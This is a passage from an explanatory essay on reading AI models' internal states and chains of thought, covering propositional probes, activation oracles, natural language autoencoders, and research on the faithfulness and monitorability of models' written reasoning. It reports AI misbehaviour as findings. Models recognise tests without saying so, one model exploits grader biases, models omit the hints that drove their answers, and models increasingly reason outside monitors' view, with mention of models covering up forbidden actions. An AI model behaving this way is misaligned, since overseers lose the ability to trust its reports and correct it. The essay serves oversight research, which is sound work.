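Chalmers replied in 1996 that to perform a computation, a system must also behave correctly in the cases that did not occur. If the computer had stored "the valve is closed", it would not have derived "the tank drains", whereas the labels on the rock don't determine what would have happened otherwise. Chalmers found that some simple devices could still pass this test, so he added that a computation's states must have parts that correspond to parts of the physical system, and that these physical parts must affect one another as the computation requires.

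This answer deals with the rock, and it is close to causal abstraction. But Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem about unrestricted translations as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because the translated network also gives the right results for swaps that never happen in normal use. Requiring each variable to have its own separate group of units would block the lookup table, but it would also exclude the network that compares pairs of objects, whose intermediate results appeared only after a rotation.

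The argument therefore applies to symbolic programs too in principle, but it matters much less for them in practice. Before anyone runs the program, the programming language and the compiler determine which memory cells hold "the tank drains". The same rules apply to every input and to other programs, and nobody adjusted them to fit this proof. With a trained network, researchers have to search for the mapping afterwards, and a search with enough freedom will find one even in a network that has learned nothing. They can reduce this problem by fixing a mapping before testing it on inputs and interventions that they did not use to find it.

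## Can a network's internal states be translated into sentences?

Comparing a network's reasoning with a proof requires finding statements in the network, but most methods so far find only concepts. Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

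Even a complete statement doesn't show whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it. Philosophers call these "propositional attitudes" because each is an attitude that someone can take to a statement. For example, a system that represents the statement that members of some group are often denied loans may believe that this happens or have it as a goal. Proofs also distinguish premises from assumptions made for the sake of argument. The two can look exactly alike, but whatever follows from such an assumption holds only under that assumption.

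### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system takes in the facts about a network's computation and writes out the network's beliefs and goals as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program has four entries, roughly as follows.

1. Goal: I win this game.
2. Judgment (credence 0.8): if I move the queen to f8, I will win.
3. Goal: I move the queen to f8.
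4. Action: I move the queen to f8.

A credence is a degree of belief, so the program is 80% sure of entry 2. No log could list everything a system believes, because a system that believes the tank drains arguably also believes that the tank drains or the moon is made of cheese, and any other statement could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgments or the most significant attitudes, or letting users search for the entries they need.

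"Reason logging" would link an earlier entry to a later one whenever the first played a substantial part in forming the second. Entry 3 would cite entries 1 and 2, much as a line of a proof cites the lines it came from. But these links would record causes, so the log would include bad inferences too. If a network inferred from the tank draining that the valve is open, an accurate log would show that step, while a proof checker would reject it.

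The philosopher David Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Nobody knows that much about a human brain, but engineers can record every weight and activation of a network. They still need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. According to Chalmers, most such theories appeal to information (what the state correlates with), to use (what the state causes), or to both. Researchers can test for information with probes and for use by intervening on the state.

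None of this requires the network to have a mind. In the broad sense Chalmers intends, even a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. He expects the research to take decades and finds each of four existing methods useful but incomplete.

| Method | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Deals with whole facts, such as where the Eiffel Tower is | Tests one chosen fact at a time, and the results depend on wording |
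| Probes | Can detect whether a statement is true | Need training on cases where researchers already know the truth |
| Sparse autoencoders | List features that nobody chose in advance | Find mostly concepts |
| Chain of thought | Comes in sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Often misdescribes the process or leaves steps out |

Some dictionary features may stand for statements. One feature in an Anthropic model seems to represent that a piece of code is unsafe. But Chalmers rules out a separate feature for every statement, and by Miller's estimate, there are too many English sentences for each to have its own. So researchers need a way to tell when a network has combined *Australia* and *hot* into "Australia is hot".

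### Binding Greg to Italy

Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) developed a method called propositional probes that does some of this. If a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Laura lives in Peru, for example, the method works in three stages.

1. One probe finds the names in the model's activations, and another finds the countries.
2. A binding probe works out which name goes with which country.
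3. The program writes out the results as LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Peru).

The second stage relies on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), who found that a model adds a kind of tag to the patterns for things that belong together. The tags lie in a small set of directions called the binding subspace. In a simplified example, Greg and Italy both have the tag (1, 0), while Laura and Peru both have the tag (0, 1). Comparing two tags means multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers, and adding the results. Greg and Italy score 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, while Greg and Peru score 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags inside a model, it answered as if the people had swapped countries.

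Smolensky's scheme multiplies a name's pattern by the pattern for its role. Here the tag is added instead, so a probe for "Greg" can work wherever the text says he lives. This partly solves the binding problem for someone inspecting the network, at least for short texts about a few people.

Feng and colleagues trained their probes on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The probes still recovered the facts in the text when a malicious instruction, a hidden backdoor or a gender bias led the model to answer incorrectly, which makes them useful for detecting answers that contradict the text. But the recovered statements did not determine the answers in those cases, so an inspector can't tell from a list of such statements which ones the model used.

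The method also doesn't read the whole statement from the network. It detects a name, a country and a bond between them, and the researchers supply "lives in". If the text said that Greg had refused to move to Italy, the model would presumably still bind the two, and the program could wrongly report that he lives there. The difficulty with "kill" and "humans" therefore remains for any relation the researchers did not plan for. Because the method extracts facts given in the text, its output resembles a proof's premises more than the proof's intermediate conclusions.

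### Asking questions about activations

Language models can already write about nearly anything, so researchers have tried to train one to translate a network's activations into sentences. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues published a study of activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about activations. The researcher inserts an activation from one model into the oracle's input, where a word would normally go, and adds a question in plain English.

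Training an oracle requires questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from an earlier dataset, in which a user tells a model to include a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. The oracle has to use activations from that conversation to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user.

Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could recover information that researchers had trained into a model but that did not appear in the text it was processing. The oracles had not been trained on activations from a model altered in this way. This shows that they can generalise beyond their training, but such generalisation also makes it hard to know when to trust them.

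Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on a single narrow set of questions and found that simple rewording could move the oracles' scores up or down by about 10%. The oracles also confidently made up answers. One oracle, given activations from an exchange about bypassing electronic locks, explained the model's reply by how memorable a brand name was, which had nothing to do with the exchange.

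A question also gives the oracle a hint. If an inspector asks whether the model concluded that the tank drains, the oracle may answer yes just because that conclusion is sensible. Asking for a description without a question avoids this problem, but leaves no known answers to train the oracle on.

### From activation to text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, replace the missing answers with a test that a computer can score. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

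1. Run the model under study on some text and record its activations h at one layer.
2. Give h to the "verbalizer", a copy of that model, which writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the "reconstructor", another copy that stops at the layer h came from. It outputs a guess, ĥ.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖².

This is the reconstruction term that sparse autoencoders use, with English text in place of a list of features. The reconstructor learns from its errors in the ordinary way. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: descriptions that lead to a better guess become more likely. The researchers report the result as

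score = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation).

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their scores rose. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the start of a text and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where it broke off. This training alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Later they checked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems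 to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also ran five tests in which they knew what a description should mention. Training improved the results on all five, though not always by much. On a classification test, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. They acknowledge that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five. The tests are useful for comparing versions of the method, but they can't show that it reveals anything a reader of the text would miss.

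### Editing a description

Editing the descriptions provides better evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's state at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and its carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's state. At sufficient strength, this stopped the model from writing "rabbit". The model produced the intended kind of rhyme about half the time, usually with "mouse" or "house".

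The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may just have made that word more likely. In a second experiment that avoided this problem, a user asked for an odd number, while the instructions behind the conversation indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change of the same kind had less effect.

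The edit contained nothing about which number to choose, so it seems to have changed something the model used in choosing. At least in this example, the descriptions pass tests of both of Chalmers's criteria, information and use. But small changes to the prompt altered the model's choices, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour with the public version of the model.

### What auditors found

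Anthropic used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model had to do a sum using a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the sum, and they outweighed those for the tool's answer.

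The descriptions also helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian and other languages. They mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, as if the model had taken the user for a native speaker of it. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 16% of cases where a model had a chance to take destructive actions while coding, descriptions of its internal states showed signs that it recognised a test, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, these signs tended to become rarer, as they should if the descriptions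 track what the model represents.

The percentages are useful for comparisons, but they are not probabilities that the model believes it is in a test. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than the model's own writing did. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion didn't mention it. If a description leaves out a statement, an inspector can't conclude that the statement is absent from the network.

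Another experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit perceived biases in the system that graded its answers. This led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI auditor had to find their common cause without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic, auditors with the new method's descriptions still failed most of the time, but they succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors without them.

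### A white jacket and a Korean chronicle

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, but the prompt has no such line. Another, of a text about Korean historical records, named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text, and this rate stayed roughly flat throughout training.

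Claims about the general theme ("historical records of the Joseon dynasty") were true more often than claims about named people, and alleged quotations were among the least reliable details. Most false claims were still related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes and put less weight on single details.

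This makes it hard to read a proof from the descriptions, because proofs depend on details. "Something about a tank and whether it drains" would get the theme right, but a reader can't apply modus ponens without knowing whether the tank drains.

The error rates also cover only claims that someone can check against the text, which excludes claims about what the model has concluded. Nobody knows whether those claims are wrong more or less often.

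### Does good reconstruction make a sentence true?

A high score means the reconstructor can guess the activation well from the description. But the description can still be wrong on the point that matters. Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first is 3 for stories about tanks and −3 for other stories, and the second is 1 if something drains and −1 if it doesn't. The mean state is (0, 0).

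A story about a tank that does not drain has the state (3, −1). The verbalizer writes "the tank drains", and the reconstructor guesses (3, 1). The squared error is 2² = 4, and the squared distance from the mean is 3² + 1² = 10, so the score is

1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

A system that always made this mistake could therefore score as well as some of the real systems, even though its descriptions would get the topic right and the statement wrong. More training should help if the difference between draining and not draining accounts for enough of the activation, but a distinction can matter a great deal to the model's answer even when missing it adds very little to the squared error.

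False details can improve a reconstruction. For example, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates to the reconstructor that the text concerns Korean history. When the researchers deleted claims one by one, removing true claims worsened the reconstruction most on average, but removing related false claims worsened it more than removing unrelated ones. The results for individual texts were noisy, so this test can't reliably identify which claims are false.

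The opposite problem would be harder to detect. Suppose a network represents the facts that the valve is open and that an open valve drains the tank, but hasn't combined them. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could draw the conclusion and write "the tank drains". The inspector would then find line 4 of the proof in the description even though the network under study never derived it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbalizer could in principle go beyond the activation in this way, and that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence. They think the verbalizer has less opportunity to do this than a model that sees the whole text, because it receives only one activation.

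A system that translates a network's internal states into sentences may add content that the network lacks, as may flexible translations of activations into algorithms. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are less able to add such content.

One way to test the sentences is to see whether they help people or programs predict what the model will do. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour by language models and edited the prompts to find what caused it. They then asked AI agents to predict the effects of these edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that had only the transcript. The tools' output may still have been accurate, but it did not help the agents identify what the behaviour depended on, which is what someone inspecting a model's reasoning most needs to know.

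### Which statement came from which?

None of these methods produces the links that Chalmers calls reason logging. Propositional probes yield a list of facts in no particular order. An inspector can ask an oracle why a model reached a conclusion, but the answer may be a plausible guess. Natural language autoencoders describe one activation at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the autoencoders can't currently show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm the model follows.

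Methods that are better at showing how a network's internal states are linked tend to be worse at translating them into sentences. Attribution graphs connect features, and the word patterns in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* let researchers test whether an answer depends on a concept such as *spider*. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved these patterns by grouping similar activations, calculating patterns for each group, and mostly discarding groups that give poor results. In preliminary tests, their method found the intermediate values in a model's reasoning more reliably, but these values are still concepts rather than sentences.

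Researchers could try combining descriptions with interventions. Suppose one description includes "the valve is open" and a later one includes "the tank drains". An inspector could edit the first description, put it through the reconstructor, and see whether the later description changes to "the tank does not drain". A positive result would support a link between the two statements. In the rhyme and reward experiments, the researchers looked at how their edits changed what the model wrote, which tests only the last link in such a chain.

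Some researchers hope that future systems will be able to identify which earlier words shaped a given state, or predict what an intervention would reveal, without anyone running the experiment. That would come closer to reason logging. But the answers would be predictions, so inspectors would still have to run some of the experiments to know how often the answers were right.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

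Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining networks completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the previous year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had described a similar change in Google DeepMind's team.

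Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is proving tractable. The gaps in attribution graphs and the unstable features of sparse autoencoders are examples of this difficulty. Translation is a more modest goal, since a translation can be useful without explaining how the network arrived at the state it describes.

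Translation also suits the questions Anthropic now has to answer. Lindsey writes that after a model has attacked a real computer system or tried to cover up a forbidden action, an investigation often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already uses translation tools as a basis for monitoring models in use, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main protection.

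Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanation. He thinks researchers were wrong to give up on interpreting a network's own units. In the image network that helped persuade them to give up, almost none of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata finds that at least 99% of them are after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. If he is right, researchers could study the units and connections directly, with AI agents running many of the experiments, but they would still have to work out which statements the units jointly represent.

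## Is a written chain of thought as good as a proof?

An inspector can read a model's written reasoning as whole sentences in order, which methods for reading activations rarely provide. For the valve problem, the chain of thought might look like this.

| Chain of thought | As part of a proof |
|---|---|
| The valve is open, so the tank drains. | Follows, but only with a premise that the text leaves out |
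| Factory alarms are loud. | Neither a premise nor a consequence of the premises |
| So the alarm sounds. | Follows from the first line and another unstated premise |

The answer is right, and most people would accept the argument. A proof checker would reject it, because the second line has no source and the other two don't cite theirs. A reader can easily fill the gaps in three lines, but a model may write thousands of words on a hard problem. Telling whether a missing step is obvious or false then takes judgment.

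Without fixed rules, a program can only estimate whether a written step is sound. In *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress each step of a solution into a few features, then used those features to predict whether the step was correct. On school maths problems, the predictions were right for 79% to 81% of steps, against 70% for a naive baseline. On a harder set, predictions of whether a step was logical were right 72% to 77% of the time, against a baseline of 55%. These predictions are useful, but a checker that misjudged one line in five would be unusable for proofs.

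A chain of thought is a weaker justification than a proof, but it could be better evidence of how the answer was reached. The printed proof of the Robbins conjecture leaves out nearly all of the eight-day search behind it, while a model writes its chain of thought before it answers and often includes failed attempts.

### What a model does with its own text

Each token a model writes becomes part of its input, so a result from the last layer can re-enter at the first. This raises the limit of L / d steps in a row, for a model with L layers and at least d layers per step. With n written tokens before the answer, the limit is

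(n + 1) × L / d.

A model with 40 layers that needs ten layers for each reasoning step can take four steps without writing anything down, and up to 24 if it writes five tokens first. The 24 is an upper limit, since most tokens don't record a new result. But this limit rises as the model writes more text, whereas the number of layers is fixed. Pan and colleagues cite proofs that written steps let a transformer solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size).

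Vivien Cabannes and colleagues (2024) also identified "iteration heads", attention heads that look up the previous intermediate result in the written text so that the model can compute the next one. The text works as external memory, much as paper does for the person multiplying 343 by 822 in Bechtel's example.

But the model doesn't have to rely on that memory alone. Pan and colleagues describe a study by Yifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) of models that tracked a changing situation in writing. Units in the later layers also tracked the situation, and did so correctly even when some written steps were missing or wrong. Subhabrata Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that some parts of a model worked through the steps while others worked toward the answer directly from the question. An error in the text may therefore have no effect on the answer, whereas a false line in a proof can invalidate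 every line that depends on it.

### Hints that models leave out

Chains of thought did poorly in early tests of faithfulness. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a built-in bias. In one version, every worked example in the prompt had (A) as its correct answer. In another, the user suggested an answer. Such biases lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer and found only one that mentioned the bias.

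Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, tested whether a model's answer depended on its written chain of thought by cutting the text short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. The results varied widely between tasks. Compared with giving no reasoning, writing it out changed fewer than 10% of answers on three of the eight tasks, but more than 60% on algebra word problems.

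These models had not been trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. They used six kinds of hint and counted only cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint appeared in Claude's chain of thought in 25% of these cases and in R1's in 39%. Claude's chains of thought were longer on average when they omitted the hint (2,064 tokens against 1,439), so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

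Leaving out the hint is not a fault by the standards of proof, because a valid argument for A is valid whether its author found it unaided or started from a professor's remark. But some hints pointed to wrong answers, and a chain of thought that supports one of these answers without mentioning the hint fails both as a justification and as a report of how the model reached the answer.

Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found failures without planting any hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. They found such contradictions in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The arguments in a contradictory pair can't both be sound, and no proof system with consistent premises would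 allow both conclusions.

The same Claude model had an unfaithfulness rate of 0.04% on the pairs but failed to mention a hint in 75% of cases, so quoting a single rate could be misleading. The pairs detect only a bias strong enough to produce a contradiction, and the hint test covers only cases in which a model has already followed a hint.

### Tests inside the network

These experiments look only at the model's input and output text. Newer experiments compare the model's internal states with and without written reasoning.

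Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, gave two small models school maths problems, either alone or after three worked solutions to other problems. They then copied a few features from the run with worked solutions into the run without them. This made the correct answer more likely in the model with 2.8 billion weights but had no reliable effect in the one with 70 million. Because the written steps in the prompt belonged to other problems, the experiment mainly shows that worked examples usefully change a model's internal state. It gives little evidence about whether a model's own steps describe its reasoning.

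Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to addressing that question in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They tested five open models, with up to nine billion weights each, on four sets of questions about maths, logic and science.

1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers record its features at the point where it gives the answer.
2. The model writes a chain of thought first, and they record its features at the same point.
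3. They find the features that are active in both runs.
4. They remove these shared features from the direct run and measure

   Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features).

A large Δp means the direct answer depends on features that are also active after written reasoning. A value near zero suggests the written reasoning may be an afterthought.

Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability of the answer substantially, while removing the same number of random features that were active only in the direct run made almost no difference. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Among examples with above-median overlap, about 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with 50% expected by chance. Finding the same concepts in both runs would therefore have revealed very little about what the answer depended on. Larger models tended to have a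 higher Δp than smaller ones from the same family.

The researchers also looked at what the features stood for. In a question about whether Chinese folk art needs protection, the shared features included cultural heritage, formal examination-style text, and translation from Chinese into English. The chain of thought covered the crisis in folk art but not translation. It left out some features that mattered to the answer and included some content that matched none of the strongest features.

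Two choices limit what an inspector can learn from Δp. Wang and colleagues used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning. This keeps gains in accuracy out of the measurement, but it also excludes the questions on which writing changed the answer. The method also compares concepts, so a chain of thought could use all the concepts the model had represented and still state the opposite of what the model had represented.

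### When the model has to write

A hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is A" takes no working out, so a model can use it within a single pass without mentioning it in the text. But if a task needs more steps than the layers allow, an ordinary transformer has to write intermediate results in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by Tomek Korbak and more than thirty colleagues, bases much of its case for monitoring chains of thought on this argument. It calls such monitoring an imperfect and possibly fragile but promising way to spot an intention to misbehave.

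Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) distinguish between a chain of thought as rationalization and a chain of thought as computation. When they repeated earlier experiments on unfaithful reasoning but made the unwanted behaviour difficult enough to require written steps, the models showed their reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in a similar experiment that year that when a hint was too complex for a model to use without writing, the model nearly always wrote about it.

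One of Yanda Chen's results seems to point the other way. Claude mentioned hints 44% less often, in relative terms, on a set of very hard science questions than on easier ones, and R1 mentioned them 32% less often. But the relevant difficulty is that of the step an inspector wants to see, which here is using the hint. The hints were no harder to use on the hard questions, and a simple hint even lets a model avoid the difficult part of the question.

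Lanham's results fit this too, since the text made little difference on easy science questions and a large one on algebra. Zayne Sprague and colleagues (2025), whom Pan and colleagues cite, found a similar pattern across 20 benchmarks. Written reasoning brought large gains mainly in maths and symbolic logic, the subjects in which people most often write proofs, and much smaller gains, or even losses, elsewhere.

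If a model needs a written chain of thought to reach its answer, the intermediate results have to pass through the text. But the text doesn't have to describe them clearly or include whatever made the model choose one approach over another. For example, a model that needs "the tank drains" to get any further has to record it in some form, but it can leave out that it started from the alarm because of something the user had said.

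For that reason, some researchers now study how much a reader can infer from the text, whether or not it is stated explicitly. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. The first changes the model's situation and checks whether a reader can detect the effect. The second checks whether a reader can tell which process produced an answer, and the third checks whether a reader can predict some property of the outcome. OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reading the reasoning of models such as GPT-5 Thinking can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone.

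### Reasoning in vectors

The argument from necessity relies on the assumption that a model can carry a result back to its first layer only by writing a token. Researchers have built models that instead take the long list of numbers they would normally convert into a word and feed that list back in as the next input. This saves the work of writing, and the list can carry more information than one word could, but it leaves the inspector no text to read.

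CODI, a 2025 design by Zhenyi Shen and colleagues, learns from written reasoning to reason in hidden vectors. During training, the same network acts as a teacher that writes out each step and as a student that produces a fixed number of hidden vectors and then the answer. Training pushes the student's internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, investigated whether the student goes through the steps. They used a small version with three layers and six hidden vectors, and sums in which every intermediate result is known. Start with the first number. At each step, multiply by the next number, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 50. For 6, 9 and 4, the steps are

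6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5

5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

The answer is 21, and a proof of it would include the intermediate result, 5.

With two steps, as here, the model does compute the 5. Liang and Pan could read this intermediate result from all six vectors using the model's own method for turning states into words. To see whether the answer depended on it, they ran the model with a wrong second number, then restored the correct state at one position at a time. Restoring the state just before the vectors brought accuracy back to 100%. Accuracy was about 80% for the first vector and, in the earlier layers, about 70% for the second. For later vectors it was zero, although the 5 was still readable there. The model copied the last number, 4, straight to the position of the answer, bypassing the vectors.

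On three-step problems, the model still formed both intermediate results. On problems with four to 31 steps, Liang and Pan could find only the last one or two, even when they gave the model up to 20 vectors.

The missing steps are partly a feature of the task. If a number is multiplied by 10 and divided by 50, the remainder is always 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so the result hardly depends on what came before. Of the numbers from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50 and erase some information in this way. The chance that none of the last three multiplications does so is

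(20/49)³ ≈ 0.07.

The model can therefore often do well with a rough summary of the early steps. If the divisor is a prime number such as 41, no multiplication erases information, so every earlier number still affects the answer. On these problems, accuracy dropped sharply and Liang and Pan could no longer find even the last intermediate result. They got the same pattern when they replaced arithmetic with lookup tables, which suggests that the difference comes from the loss of information rather than from some peculiarity of primes.

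This is a tiny model of a particular design, so the details may not apply to larger ones. It does show that training a model on written steps doesn't guarantee that it will keep those steps once it stops writing them out, and that researchers can inspect hidden vectors, at least when they know every possible intermediate result in advance. Otherwise, they would need the methods for translating activations, which introduce their own errors.

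### How much the writing still reveals

Frontier models are doing more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties needed for monitoring are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

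AISI gave models maths problems and allowed them no written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in maths competitions about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was at most about six minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, not how many steps a network needs. Still, an inspector can no longer assume that the model had to write down its reasoning to solve problems between those two levels.

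*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), an OpenAI study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, traces models' ability to reason without writing to initial training that makes them better at predicting text and to some changes in architecture. Other parts of training can give models more control over what their reasoning text contains. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI described that control as surprisingly low, which it considered good news for oversight. Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

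Developers want initial training to improve text prediction anyway, so they won't easily avoid this effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish their figures, as OpenAI has done. The post also mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its internal state through the same layers several times. If the reports are right, the model can take more steps before each word than its number of layers would suggest. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) describes safety researchers who believe the model reasons less in visible text than its predecessors.

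Developers may be able to train models to write more revealing chains of thought. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) used extra training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose text researchers had deliberately made less revealing. In models that hadn't been altered this way, it made the text more relevant to the final answer. These results are encouraging, but a chain of thought can predict an answer very well and still give the wrong account of how the model reached it. Checking that account would still take interventions like those Lanham's group used on the text and Wang's group used on the activations.

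## What becomes visible when a network is joined to a proof system?

A proof checker would reject most written chains of thought, but engineers can connect a network to a program that works only with explicit statements, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version as a cycle in which engineers translate known rules into a network, train it on examples, run it, and then extract rules from it to explain what it has learned.

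### From weights to a rule

Suppose a single unit controls the factory's alarm. It has four inputs, each on or off, and switches on when its total exceeds 3.6.

| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| The pressure is low | 2.0 |
| The water level is falling | 1.8 |
| The floor is wet | 1.7 |
| The pump is humming | 0.4 |

Low pressure with a falling level gives 3.8, and low pressure with a wet floor gives 3.7, both of which are enough. A falling level and a wet floor give only 3.5. A reasonable summary is that the unit comes on if at least two of the first three conditions hold. Researchers call this an M-of-N rule.

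The three-condition rule agrees with the unit on 15 of the 16 possible inputs. It fails when the level is falling and the floor is wet but nothing else is on. A one-condition rule, "the unit comes on if the pressure is low", agrees on 13. An exact rule needs five conditions: at least two of the first three, and at least one of low pressure and a humming pump. The best rule depends on the factory. If most leaks wet the floor and lower the level without affecting the pressure, the three-condition rule is wrong about the case that matters most.

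M-of-N rules are compact. A single rule can require "at least 5 of these 10 conditions", which would take 252 ordinary if-then rules, one for each choice of five conditions.

Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, searched deep networks for symbolic rules, with an adjustable penalty on the rules' complexity. In general, only the final layer, which turns the last hidden activations into an answer, had rules that were both simple and accurate. Those rules refer to hidden units, so they show which combinations of units produce an answer but not what the units stand for. Odense used other methods to visualize what each unit responded to.

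Extracting rules from every layer would fill that gap, but errors accumulate. If the rules for each of three layers are right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time. Odense concludes that complexity is the main difference between networks and symbolic systems. Some set of rules will usually match the network closely, but it may be no easier to read than the weights.

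Where short rules exist, they can expose serious faults. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) recall a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A rule-learning program found that asthma lowered the risk. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but it would have been a dangerous reason to send them home. The most accurate model was a neural network trained on the same data, but the researchers decided not to use it, partly because they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

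### A second system that explains the first

Some philosophers propose leaving the network as it is and building a separate, transparent system that approximates its outputs. For a network that processes language, the second system might translate each sentence into a logical formula. This approach places no limits on the network's design, and engineers can improve the explanations without retraining the network. Supporters add that people may work similarly, with one process making a decision and another explaining it.

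People can also be wrong about what influenced their choices. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked, nearly all denied that its position had influenced them.

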